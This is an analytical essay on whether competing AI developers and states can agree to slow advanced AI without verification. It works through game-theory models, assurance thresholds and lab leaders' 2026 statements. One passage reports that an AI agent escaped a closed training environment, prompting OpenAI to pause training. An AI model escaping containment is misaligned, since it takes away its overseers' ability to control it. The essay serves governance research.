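# Whether rival AI developers need verification to agree on safety

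## What the question asks

Companies and governments that develop advanced AI compete to build it first, and many of the people in charge say they would move more slowly, or test more before release, if their rivals did the same. Arms negotiators have long faced the same problem with missiles and warheads, and they usually respond by writing down a limit and agreeing on a way to check it. AI has few such checks. In *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), 1,171 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research, which they believe the world now lacks. The question is how much rivals could agree on without such tools, using only what they could find out about each other.

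Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, described the problem at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos in January 2026. In a joint session on 20 January, Hassabis said that a slightly slower pace might be good, so that society could get the transition right, but that it "would require some coordination". Amodei thought AI better than humans at everything might be one or two years away, and wished it would take the five to ten years that Hassabis expected. When the moderator said that he could just slow down, Amodei replied that geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace. According to the Forum's transcript, he said it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement" under which both sides slow down. Hassabis answered "I think so" when asked on a different panel that week whether he would advocate a pause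 if every company and country joined in, according to Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help*.

Later accounts have run these remarks together. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a model of firms whose race may end in disaster, quotes Amodei as agreeing with Hassabis about a pause: "I would prefer that. I think that would be better for the world." Those words answered the moderator's hope that AI would take a little longer to arrive. It is also unclear who said them, since the Forum's machine-made transcript credits Hassabis and the summary in dig.watch's *The Day After AGI* (2026) credits Amodei. So in January Amodei supported a slower pace, which is weaker than a pause. On 6 December he backed a pause conditionally, writing that the US industry should stop only as part of a global pause that included China. AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should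 only pause AI development if China does* (2026) reports that he called the chances of China joining "very low", "but we should try".

### Enforceable, verifiable, visible

In January Amodei was looking for an enforceable agreement. In December he was talking about a "truly global, verifiable pause", as quoted in The News International's *Anthropic CEO’s global AI pause proposal draws response from China* (2026). "Enforceable" and "verifiable" have different meanings, though people often use them interchangeably.

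A *binding commitment* is a promise that an outside power can enforce, as a court enforces a contract. *Verification* means agreed procedures, such as inspections, that one party uses to check that another is keeping its promise. *Monitoring* is broader and includes any way of learning what a rival is doing, with or without its consent, from reading its research papers to photographing its data centres from orbit.

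Each of these can exist without the others. Two states might admit inspectors to each other's data centres under a treaty that no court could enforce, and if the inspectors found cheating, the injured state would have to respond on its own. Two companies might sign a contract that a judge would uphold, yet have no procedure for detecting a breach. And a developer can closely monitor a rival that has promised nothing. Most treaties between great powers are not binding in this strict sense, and last as long as their members want them to. Japan, for example, left the Washington Naval Treaty between the world wars when it came up against the treaty's limits.

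Where nobody can enforce a promise, as between the United States and China, verification gives each side credible information about the other but cannot compel either to comply. If that is all it does, other sources of credible information might partly replace it, and the dispute is over how much.

### Two games

Whether information is enough depends on what each developer wants. Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can describe this. Its central idea is the *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices, one for each player, in which no player could do better by changing only their own choice. An equilibrium is therefore stable, but it isn't necessarily good for any of the players.

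Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose once whether to hold back or race, without seeing the other's choice. The tables below list A's payoff first. Higher payoffs are better, and the numbers are made up.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. A does better by racing either way, and the same is true for B, so the only Nash equilibrium is for both to race and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both held back. The game is called the prisoner's dilemma after a story about two suspects, each of whom does better by informing on the other. Knowing what B will do doesn't change A's choice, because A would race even if it were certain that B would hold back.

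| Stag hunt | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

The second story concerns two hunters who can bring down a stag only together, though either can catch a hare alone. Now A's best choice is to match B. There are two equilibria, both holding back and both racing, and which one the players reach depends on what they expect of each other. A's *assurance*, *p*, is the probability A gives to B's holding back. On average, holding back is worth 4*p* to A, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2. Holding back is therefore better for A on average when *p* is above two thirds.

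That threshold depends on how bad it is for A to be the only one to hold back. If A's payoff in that case is −4 instead of 0, A needs *p* to be above six sevenths, or about 86 per cent. Anything that reduces the harm from misplaced trust, such as finding out early, lowers the confidence A needs.

A *self-enforcing agreement* is one that each party prefers to keep so long as it expects the others to keep it, which means that the agreed choices form a Nash equilibrium. Mutual restraint is an equilibrium in the stag hunt but not in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, though repeated play between the same rivals can change that. Mutual racing is also an equilibrium of the stag hunt, so the parties may race even when restraint would be self-enforcing. A promise of restraint does not rule this out, because A gains from B's restraint whether A holds back (4 instead of 0) or races (3 instead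 of 2). An A that planned to race would therefore promise restraint as readily as an honest one. Economists call such a promise *cheap talk*, meaning that making it does not lower the speaker's payoff and nobody can check it.

Transformer calls the situation of AI developers a prisoner's dilemma, on the ground that each executive would prefer to slow down but none will do so alone. That description also fits a stag hunt. Hassabis's "I think so" doesn't distinguish the two either, because players of both games would rank a joint pause above a joint race. The games differ in whether a developer would keep holding back once its rivals had stopped and it had a chance to pull ahead unseen, and nobody seems to have asked Hassabis whether DeepMind would. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm continues whatever its rival does when the risk of disaster is low relative to the profit from going on, but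 wants to stop if and only if its rival stops when the risk is high. The same two companies could therefore begin in something like a prisoner's dilemma and end up in a stag hunt as the technology grew more dangerous.

### Four things to know about a rival

"Knowing what the other side is doing" covers at least four kinds of knowledge. A rival's capability and its view of the risk affect the payoffs in the tables, while its safety practice and whether it has stopped are moves in the game.

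*Capability* is how close a developer is to the technology it is racing to build. Companies can learn this about each other fairly easily, at least for products on sale, since anyone can buy access to a released model and test it. It is less clear how this knowledge affects a race. A developer that learns it is far ahead may feel free to take more care, while one that learns it is a few weeks behind may cut its testing short to catch up.

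A developer's *safety practice* is what it does to lower the chance of disaster, such as testing, delaying or restricting a model. Most of this happens inside the company, out of rivals' sight. In September 2026 Amodei proposed that leading companies give independent evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with offices, badges and company laptops. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for anyone else, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said his company would follow, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Rivals would still have to trust the evaluators and rely on what they were free to share.

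The *risk assessment* is a developer's own estimate of how likely its work is to cause disaster. It may be the most valuable of the four to know, because a company sure that its rival feared disaster would have reason to think the rival was in a stag hunt. But no inspector can examine a belief, and a developer that wants others to slow down has a motive to exaggerate its estimate. A developer can share *verifiable evidence*, which is information the receiver can confirm, such as a test result that the rival can reproduce. Even then, the two may interpret it differently. Euronews' *Can OpenAI and Anthropic agree on when to slow down AI?* (2026) describes the two companies sharing data on how fast their models improve while disagreeing on how to measure the improvement and when to slow down. A proposal by Hassabis, reported by Semafor, could partly address this. Developers would share new models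 with a US standards body 30 days before launch, and the leading labs could coordinate a slowdown if major risks came to light. The decision to slow down would then depend more on a shared finding and less on each company's private estimate.

The last question is whether a rival *has stopped or slowed*. A pause depends on this more than on anything else, but it is hard to establish because a laboratory that has stopped training new models can look, from outside, much like one that trains them in secret. The *detection lag*, the time between a rival's change of conduct and when others learn of it, also matters. In the Fudenberg and Koh model, if the lag is long enough, it is possible that neither firm ever stops.

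### Companies and states

At Davos Amodei drew a sharp line between rival companies and rival states. If the United States stopped selling advanced chips to China, he argued, what remained would be "competition between me and Demis", and he was very confident that the two of them could work that out. (This would deal with the foreign rival by holding it back, which is a substitute for an agreement with it.)

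The distinction has some merit. Companies in one country answer to the same courts, so they can, at least in principle, sign binding contracts. Antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, complicates a pact to slow down, although Altman has said that OpenAI need not wait for an exemption before acting on safety. Staff also move between companies and take their knowledge of how things are done with them. Amodei worked at OpenAI before co-founding Anthropic, and in the week of the Davos meeting, Humans&, a new laboratory with founders from Anthropic, Google and xAI, raised $480 million. Companies also have to sell what they make, which exposes it to competitors, though trade secrets and unreleased models limit how much competitors can see.

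No court could make a great power comply with an agreement. States' scientists rarely go to work for the other side, a military programme may never put a product on the market, and officials who leak secrets can go to prison. But states can watch each other in ways that companies cannot, using satellites and other intelligence methods that don't require entering a rival's territory. Arms-control specialists call these methods *national technical means*.

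The rivalry between companies also sits within a rivalry between countries. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that on a single Saturday in September 2026, the four biggest AI laboratories all endorsed a slower pace of development. A few days later, ABC News listed competition with other countries and resistance from President Trump among the obstacles. Even if the companies trusted one another completely, they might still race because they distrusted another country.

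### What "needed" could mean

The claim that AI developers need verification could mean any of three things. The boldest is that no agreement is possible without it. A single unverified agreement that rivals kept despite a real temptation to cheat would refute that.

A more modest claim is that agreements fail more often without verification. This is hard to test because the parties decide whether to insist on checks, and they probably forgo them when the temptation to cheat is weakest. Unverified agreements may therefore have a good record only because their terms were easy to keep.

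Perhaps only some terms of an agreement require verification. Amodei's September plan ranked possible agreements with authoritarian governments by how feasible he thought they were. He considered a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, the easiest. Testing models before release, possibly through a global standards body, would be harder, and a "speed limit" on AI systems that develop improved versions of themselves would be harder still. He was ranking political difficulty, but the need for verification plausibly rises in the same order. A government gives up little by renouncing a use it does not want, whereas secretly breaking a speed limit might win it the race. However, Amodei argued that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up relatively little strategic advantage. If he is right, small violations would also gain little,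 and fairly coarse monitoring might be enough to catch the large ones.

No one kind of evidence can settle all three claims. A formal model can refute the boldest claim by exhibiting a case in which restraint is stable without checks, but the result holds only under the model's assumptions and cannot show how common such cases are. Informal arguments, for instance that a shared understanding of the danger would be enough, are useful mainly for exposing the premises the answer depends on. Experiments can show whether people reach the better equilibrium of a stag hunt, though the stakes are nothing like those of an AI race. Arms control offers real stakes and decades of history, but few cases, and it has the selection problem just described. Engineering studies of chips and data centres bear on what verification could detect and at what price, but not on whether rivals could manage without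 it. The conduct of AI companies and governments is the most direct evidence but so far the thinnest, since much of it consists of announcements. The laboratories had jointly turned towards a slower pace less than three months before Amodei set out his condition for a pause in December.

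## Game theory: when restraint needs no enforcement

People who say that AI developers cannot hold back without enforcement are usually thinking of the prisoner's dilemma. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that any arms-control deal over superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) would be extremely unstable because breaking out of it would be too easy. In 2026 Hunter Ash wrote that deterrence could not work unless the chance of disaster was "well north of 50%". A philosophy teacher who posts as ikaxas replied to both in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, on the forum LessWrong in August 2026. Others had already challenged the premise, including Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who objected in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that racing makes opponents more likely to race, and Grace, who doubted in *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026) that going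 fast is clearly good even for the selfish. The post by ikaxas adds a model small enough to work through by hand, with an exact condition under which restraint needs no enforcement.

### Where the game changes

Two developers, A and B, each decide once whether to build superintelligence or hold back. If neither builds, nothing changes and both get 0. If only one builds, it loses control of its AI with probability *q*, a disaster that gives both sides *D*, a large negative payoff. Otherwise the builder gets *W* for winning and the other gets *L*, which is negative because the winner uses its AI to take things from the loser. The loser is harmed as much as the winner benefits, so *L* = −*W*. If both build, each has an even chance of finishing first, and only the first AI can cause the disaster, assuming it could defeat or prevent a second.

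The last two columns of the table set *W* at 1, *L* at −1 and *D* at −9.

| What happens | Payoff to A | *q* = 5% | *q* = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither builds | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only A builds | (1 − *q*)*W* + *qD* | 0.5 | −1 |
| Both build | *qD* | −0.45 | −1.8 |
| Only B builds | (1 − *q*)*L* + *qD* | −1.4 | −2.6 |

If B builds, A does better by building too, in either column. The type of game therefore depends on what A would do if B held back. Building alone is better than leaving things as they are when (1 − *q*)*W* is greater than *q*|*D*|, which means when *q* is below

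*q*∗ = *W* / (*W* + |*D*|).

When the risk of disaster is below *q*∗, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side builds regardless of what the other does, although both would prefer that nobody built. Above *q*∗, it is a stag hunt, in which A wants to hold back if B does. If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, *q*∗ is 10 per cent. Ash's threshold of 50 per cent is right only for someone who thinks disaster is exactly as bad as winning is good.

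The formula compares A building alone with nobody building. A doesn't lose a race in either case, so the formula includes neither *L* nor the odds of winning. However bad coming second would be, that alone never turns the stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma.

The result depends on the ratio of *D* to *W*, which nobody can measure. One reader of the post pointed out that getting superintelligence quickly might determine whether an individual leader dies of old age or lives more or less forever. A leader who thought that way might value winning nearly as much as they feared disaster, which would put the crossover back near Ash's figure.

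### How much assurance a developer needs

According to the LessWrong post, a treaty in a stag hunt would not strictly need enforcement, and "the hard part is verification and assurance". The post does not specify how much assurance the parties would need, but its payoffs imply an amount.

Keep *W* at 1 and *L* at −1, and write *D* as −*d*. A thinks B will hold back with probability *p*. Building improves A's position by 1 − *q* whatever B does: if B holds back, it turns a standstill into a win, and if B builds, it turns a certain loss into an even contest, in each case provided there is no disaster. Building adds to the danger only if B holds back, since otherwise somebody was going to build anyway. The expected cost of that added danger is *p* × *dq*. Holding back is therefore better when *pdq* is greater than 1 − *q*, or when *p* is above

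*p*∗ = (1 − *q*) / (*dq*).

The middle column below gives this threshold for *d* = 9. The last column repeats the calculation with *L* = −9, for a developer that thinks losing would be as bad as the disaster.

| Disaster probability *q* | Assurance needed, *L* = −1 | Assurance needed, *L* = −9 |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 81% | 96% |
| 20% | 44% | 80% |
| 50% | 11% | 38% |

With *d* at 9, a developer that puts the risk at exactly 10 per cent has only just entered the stag hunt. It would need to be 100 per cent sure of its rival's restraint, so it would still race at the slightest doubt. ikaxas argues that cooperation should be possible given the laboratory heads' own beliefs, noting that Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the risk at 10 per cent or more. Cooperation is possible at such estimates, but a leader who put the risk at 12 per cent would still need to be 81 per cent sure that the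 rival would hold back. With *d* at 99, the same leader would need to be only 7 per cent sure.

At a 20 per cent risk, the fear of losing raises the assurance A needs from 44 to 80 per cent, but it doesn't change which game the two are playing. On this model, Aschenbrenner and Ash were therefore wrong to infer a prisoner's dilemma from that fear, though they could still say that it makes restraint much harder to reach.

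### If the second AI is dangerous too

ikaxas assumed that only the winner's AI could cause a disaster, but noted in the comments that relaxing this could make restraint the best choice whatever the rival does. Game theorists call such a game *harmony*.

Suppose that each AI escapes control with probability *q*, independently of the other, and that either escape is enough to cause disaster. Suppose also that B is building. If B's AI escapes, A's choice makes no difference, so A only needs to consider the case in which it doesn't. In that case, if A holds back, it loses and gets −1. If A builds, the contest is even and worth 0 on average unless A's own AI escapes, so building is worth −9*q* overall. Holding back is therefore better when *q* is above 1/9, or about 11 per cent. Because this is above the 10 per cent crossover, A would also hold back if B did, so it needs no assurance about B's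 choice. The game remains a stag hunt only when *q* is between 10 and about 11 per cent.

This is the most encouraging result in the section, but it is sensitive to the model's assumptions. If the winner could contain the loser's runaway AI half the time, the threshold would double to 22 per cent. Unlike the crossover, the threshold also depends on *L*, the payoff from losing. If *L* is −3, A holds back against a builder only when *q* is above 25 per cent, and if losing is as bad as disaster, A never holds back against a builder.

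Independence is also a strong assumption. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) compares two extremes in a simpler game where each side decides whether to start an AI that designs its own successors. Starting gives that side a benefit of 1 and causes expected damage *r* to both sides. If the damage from two such projects adds up, the game is a prisoner's dilemma at *r* = 3/4, but at *r* = 3/2 each side does best to refrain whatever the other does. If the risks don't add up at all, because such projects either always end in catastrophe or never do, the game is a stag hunt at *r* = 3/2.

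Conitzer illustrates the second case with two tenants who like candles and share a duplex that may be extremely flammable. Neither would light a candle if alone in the house, but if one is lighting them anyway, the other might as well too. Conitzer finds it odd that anyone would end up in the equilibrium where both light candles, and suggests habit as the best explanation. The tenants had always burned small candles safely, and they kept expecting each other to light candles even when only big ones were left. AI companies have likewise always expected each other to push ahead, so they may start with little assurance that their rivals will hold back, even where restraint would be stable.

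He thinks the right model is probably somewhere between the extremes. Rival laboratories train similar systems by similar methods, so their failures would probably overlap a good deal. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that a race to the bottom becomes more likely as rivals' technologies become more correlated. The danger of a second AI helps only if it deters someone from building it. If states race regardless and choose only how careful to be, the effect can reverse. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) finds that the race becomes more dangerous the more the eventual loser's conduct affects safety.

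### Models in which rivals race anyway

Several economists and strategists have reached gloomier conclusions, though they disagree with ikaxas less than their titles suggest.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the research organisation RAND, assume that exactly one of two countries will certainly develop AGI, meaning AI that can replace human thinking on most or all important tasks. Holding back means developing at a normal pace, and racing means speeding up at the expense of safety. A country that keeps to the normal pace while the other speeds up finishes first with probability *x*, which is less than one half. If either speeds up, both bear a cost *c*. Write *V*₁ for the payoff to the first country and *V*₂ for the payoff to the second. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when

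(½ − *x*)(*V*₁ − *V*₂) > *c*,

and a stag hunt, which they call a coordination game, when the inequality runs the other way.

This has the same structure as the LessWrong model. Speeding up brings a fixed gain, the left-hand side, whatever the rival does, and it adds the cost *c* only if the rival was holding back. A country should therefore hold back if its confidence that the rival will do the same exceeds the gain divided by *c*. For example, if *x* is a quarter, finishing first rather than second is worth 8, and *c* is 4, then speeding up gains 2, and a country should hold back if it is more than 50 per cent sure that its rival will. Assuming AGI is inevitable doesn't produce the dilemma and, if anything, makes restraint easier, because a country that holds back gives up only some of its chance of winning.

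Abraham and colleagues still insist on verification. They reason that a country will want to speed up if it expects its rival to, so each needs a credible signal that the other is cooperating. They also let the countries choose repeatedly until AGI arrives, so that each can punish the other's acceleration by accelerating too. Restraint can then last even where a single round would be a prisoner's dilemma, if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any one round and the returns from steady progress are high enough. But each country must be able to detect the other's acceleration in order to punish it.

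Two other models come closer to a real dispute. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2025) argues that a bigger disaster does not deter the race. Because the disaster would strike both players alike, its harm cancels out when each compares deploying now with letting the other go first. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Above a critical market size, the firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it was in the market, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

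Both arguments start from a rival that is already racing. In the LessWrong model that means *p* = 0, and there too A gains 1 − *q* by building, however large *d* is. Tan makes the same assumption when distinguishing this work from RAND's, calling the opponent's acceleration "the default rather than a strategic choice to be deterred". The cancellation is correct, but it describes the bad equilibrium of a stag hunt and does not rule out the good one. It also shows that fear alone won't get rivals out of a race. A larger disaster lowers the assurance each side needs that the other will hold back, though never to zero, and a developer that expects its rival to race has no such assurance. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors find a possible way out, in which a firm that can credibly commit to going slower should lead its competitors to slow down as well.

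Assurance is harder to get when there are more rivals. If a developer needs to be 44 per cent sure that all of its rivals will hold back, and it has five that decide independently, it must be about 85 per cent sure of each.

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) presents the model that truly departs from the stag hunt. Safety is a matter of degree in this model. Each player chooses how tightly to restrict its technology, and looser restrictions make the technology stronger in a contest for a prize. Disaster strikes everyone if the loosest restrictions any player chooses pass a threshold that nobody knows beforehand. A player's odds of winning depend on its strength raised to a power, α, so a higher α makes an edge more decisive. A player 5 per cent stronger than its only rival has odds of about 1.2 to 1 when α is 3 and more than 4 to 1 when α is 30.

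In Polborn's worked example, two players both consider disaster ten times as bad as winning is good. The safest equilibrium they can sustain carries a 7 per cent chance of disaster when α, which measures how decisive an edge from taking more risk is, equals 3, and a 42 per cent chance when it equals 30. Assurance cannot bring the risk below those levels, because a player certain of its rival's caution would still loosen its own restrictions slightly, accepting a little more risk for a much better chance of winning. If the edge is decisive enough, the only equilibrium is for both players to be as reckless as possible.

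The most important assumption is whether developers must take on the danger all at once or can do so by degrees. ikaxas has them choose between no danger and the whole of *q*, which makes cheating frightening to the cheat, while Polborn lets them cheat a little. Which model is more realistic probably depends on what an agreement covers. A promise not to build superintelligence is closer to ikaxas's model, if everyone can recognise when building starts, while a promise to test carefully is closer to Polborn's. Conitzer observes that developers can influence which model applies by defining a clear red line.

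Inequality between states creates a different problem. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a leading state and a lagging one. Each can race, with a 15 per cent chance of disaster if it wins, or pause to make its AI completely safe. A state that pauses may still finish first, so pausing while the other races can lower the danger. The model produces four "worlds". Both states race in *preemption*, and both pause in *safe harmony*. In *trust* they play a stag hunt, where each does best to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races. In *subversion* the leader pauses and the laggard races.

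The formulas produce a trust world when disaster is between about 1.6 and 8.9 times as bad as a safe win is good, assuming that the two states are equal, the winner takes everything and there is little doubt about how to build superintelligence. Above that range, each state pauses whatever the other does. If one state instead has a lead large enough to win 88 per cent of the time when both move at the same pace, there is no trust world. With that lead, when disaster is between about 1.4 and 3.6 times as bad as winning is good, the leader pauses and the laggard races, whatever the other does. Credible proof of the leader's restraint would not change the outcome, because the laggard would race even if it were certain that the leader had paused.

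### Verification that can be imperfect

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, arrive at the stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma, without estimating the risk of disaster. Like advocates of an American race to superintelligence, they assume that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational and know this. But they argue that these assumptions are reasons not to race. A rival facing permanent defeat might attack the data centres first. An AI able to overpower a superpower's armed forces would be just as dangerous to its makers if they lost control of it. Even if they kept control, it would give a handful of people enough power to end democracy at home. Each state would therefore prefer that nobody raced, and would race only if it expected the other to.

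They propose verification because they think it is unrealistic, when survival is at stake, to expect a commitment strong enough to make restraint worthwhile against a rival that races. Verification doesn't change the payoffs, but it makes cheating visible, so neither side has reason to expect or attempt it. It doesn't have to be perfect, because a state never needs to be certain of its rival's restraint, and the assurance it needs falls the more it prefers joint restraint to a joint race. They suggest that verification might mainly serve to establish initial trust, which then reinforces itself.

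It is less clear how confident a state must be that its rival will hold back, because two examples in Katzke and Futerman's paper imply very different thresholds. In the first, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. These last two figures assume that the table's cells list the column player's payoff first, as they must for the game to be a trust dilemma. Restraint is then the better choice for a state that is more than 11 per cent sure the other will hold back. In the second example, the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers as bad as losing control of its own. Katzke and Futerman conclude that the United States would build. For survival alone to favour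 holding back, it would have to be more than 90 per cent sure that China would not build.

A rough calculation shows how much imperfect inspections could help. Suppose A initially thinks B is equally likely to be building or holding back, and inspections would catch a builder 80 per cent of the time and never accuse an innocent party. If the inspectors find nothing, A's confidence that B is holding back rises from 50 to about 83 per cent. In the LessWrong model with *L* at −1 and *d* at 9, that is just enough for A to hold back too when *q* is 12 per cent. When *q* is 20 per cent, A's initial 50 per cent confidence is already enough, so the inspections are unnecessary.

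### When the two sides disagree about the risk

In the models by Abraham and colleagues and by Roussel and colleagues, both sides have the same view of the danger. Both groups leave differing views to later work. Polborn lets players differ in how much they value winning, and finds that only the most reckless player's preferences determine how much restraint the players can sustain. The LessWrong model behaves similarly.

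Suppose A puts the chance of disaster at 20 per cent and B puts it at 5 per cent, with the payoffs as in the first table. A is in a stag hunt and will hold back only if it is at least 44 per cent sure that B will too. B is in a prisoner's dilemma. If A holds back, B expects 0.5 from building and 0 from holding back. If A builds, B expects −0.45 from building and −1.4 from holding back. B therefore builds whatever A does. If A knows B's estimate, it knows that B will build, so it builds as well, because it expects −1.8 from joining the race and −2.6 from staying out. Both then build, although each would have preferred that nobody did.

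Knowing each other's beliefs more accurately doesn't help A and B, because A is right to expect B to race. Monitoring could help if it showed A that B had started, early enough for A to join the race on even terms. B would then be choosing between 0 for holding back and −0.45 for racing, so it would hold back. The other option is evidence that changes B's mind about the danger. If B's estimate rose to 12 per cent, B would be in a stag hunt too, although it would need to be 81 per cent sure that A would hold back before doing so itself.

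Suppose B's estimate has been 20 per cent all along, but A doesn't know it. A believes there is a 60 per cent chance that B's estimate is 5 per cent and a 40 per cent chance that it is 20 per cent. Since B would certainly build if its estimate were 5 per cent, A can be at most 40 per cent sure that B will hold back, which is less than the 44 per cent it needs. A therefore builds, although both sides would have held back if each had been confident that the other would. Reliable knowledge of B's estimate would remove that obstacle without any inspection of B's conduct. B's word alone would not, because B could claim an estimate of 20 per cent even if its real estimate were 5 per cent.

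## Arguments that shared understanding is enough

Knowing a rival's estimate of the risk can sometimes make inspections unnecessary, as in the last example. Some people who worry about AI think shared understanding could make them unnecessary more generally. Every developer might come to see that building is against its own interest. A developer that was behind might stop competing so that the leader could slow down. Or rivals might reason so similarly that each could count on the other to reach the same decision.

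### Persuading the rival

Almost nobody eats sand, and it takes no treaty to stop them. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, uses this example to show that the whole world can refrain from something just because people know it is bad for them. Applied to AI, the argument is:

1. If advanced AI is dangerous enough, building it is bad for the builder whatever anyone else does.
2. Everyone who could build it comes to understand this.
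3. They act in their own interest.

Conclusion: nobody builds it, and nobody has to check on anyone else.

The difficulty is deciding what counts as "dangerous enough". In Grace's model, building costs 1 unit, and a developer that builds alone takes 10 units from the other. If anyone builds, there is a probability *q* of a disaster in which each side loses 10 units and nobody takes anything. A lone builder's expected payoff is therefore 9 − 20*q*. If its rival is building, a developer loses 1 + 10*q* on average by joining in and 10 by staying out. Grace sets *q* at 50 per cent, which makes the game a stag hunt. Her payoffs imply that a developer should build whatever its rival does when *q* is below 45 per cent, match its rival between 45 and 90 per cent, and never build above 90 per cent, the only case in which building is like eating sand.

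Between 45 and 90 per cent, a developer still needs some assurance that its rival will hold back. The same payoffs give the amount.

| Probability of disaster | Assurance needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 80% |
| 60% | 50% |
| 75% | 20% |
| 90% | none |

So persuasion steadily lowers the assurance a developer needs, but removes the need only when the developer is nearly certain of disaster. Even the 90 per cent threshold is too low. A developer saves the cost of building by staying out, so the threshold depends on how large that cost is relative to the loss from disaster. The 90 per cent figure assumes the loss is ten times the cost, but Grace points out that the downside of extinction is not really ten times the cost of the research. If building cost a thousandth of what the developer stood to lose, *q* would have to be above 99.9 per cent.

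The threshold is this high partly because, in Grace's game, losing to a rival is as bad as the disaster. As in the harmony game, a developer may stay out at a much lower risk if losing is bearable and a second AI adds a danger of its own. Grace suspects that people exaggerate how bad losing would be, since any humans with vast intelligence at their disposal might have a similar chance of creating a good future. Her friends reply that a foolish winner could permanently impose values it had not thought through. Convincing developers that losing would be bearable might encourage restraint as much as convincing them that AI is deadly.

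By September 2026 the leaders of two rival companies were publicly worried. Oreskovic (2026), in *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*, reports that Altman considered a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe unacceptable. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Even so, Amodei said that slowing down would require coordination across the US industry and some kind of international pact. OpenAI says it did act alone for a time, pausing training and testing of its most capable models that month, "at a real competitive cost", after an AI agent escaped from a closed training environment. But Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that OpenAI argues shared rules are needed so that cautious laboratories don't fall behind. A developer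 in a stag hunt might behave this way if it wasn't sure enough of its rivals to hold back for long. This is weak evidence, though, because a company whose agent has just escaped has its own reasons to stop and fix the problem.

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. Like Hassabis's answer about a pause, this statement fits a prisoner's dilemma as well as a stag hunt, because it leaves open how large a chance of losing control they would accept. They also called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI".

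In her Trojan horse essay of April 2026, Grace separates what people are doing from what is in their interest. She imagines enemy cities racing to pull wooden horses through their own gates without knowing whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers. The other cities' haste doesn't show that pulling in a horse is wise or that those cities can't be persuaded to stop, though people often assume the latter when they give up on coordination.

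However, a developer could accept all of this and still trust its own system. It might sincerely agree that a typical superintelligence project has a 60 per cent chance of ending in disaster, yet put the risk of its own careful project at 5 per cent. Under Grace's payoffs, it would then build. Altman's refusal to accept a 10 per cent risk doesn't rule this out, because OpenAI would be applying that limit to its own estimate of its own models. Rivals therefore need to agree about the risk of each system as well as about AI in general, and a developer is probably least objective about the system it is building.

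Persuasion also has to reach everyone who could build dangerous AI. Grace quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, who feared that if DeepMind and Anthropic both backed off, Facebook's AI laboratory would destroy the world perhaps a year later. Grace guesses that convincing the ten most relevant laboratory leaders would bring a decent slowdown. She admits she has little evidence for this, but she thinks even a year's delay could be valuable. Stigma might restrain some of the people who aren't convinced. Grace notes that countries barely pursue human cloning or the genetic modification of people, although it could make them more competitive and they have no explicit agreement against it. Someone in China who edited the genes of babies went to prison. But the temptation is weaker than with AI, because a country that modified its children would wait decades for any advantage,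 which would give others plenty of time to respond.

### Conceding the race

A developer might have reason to hold back even against a rival that is certain to race. In one of Grace's models, AI built without safety work has a 7 per cent chance of causing doom and a further 7 per cent chance of locking in a mediocre future. The rival spends nothing on safety and has a 5 per cent chance of spoiling even a successful outcome. A developer that spends everything on safety gives up its 50 per cent chance of winning, and its safety work is half as useful to the rival as the rival's own would be. Grace finds that the developer should still spend everything on safety, provided the rival uses the work. Roughly, if getting the rival halfway to full safety halves the danger, the chance of a bad outcome falls by 7 percentage points, while the rival's certain victory adds only about 2.5 points.

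Contributors to AI-safety forums have taken this idea further and suggested that the trailing developer should drop out of the race. They assume that a race forces both sides to cut corners, that the leader would take more care if nobody were chasing it, and that the trailing developer would rather see its rival succeed than see everyone die. Under these assumptions, if the race is dangerous enough, the trailing developer does better by dropping out, even without a promise from the leader.

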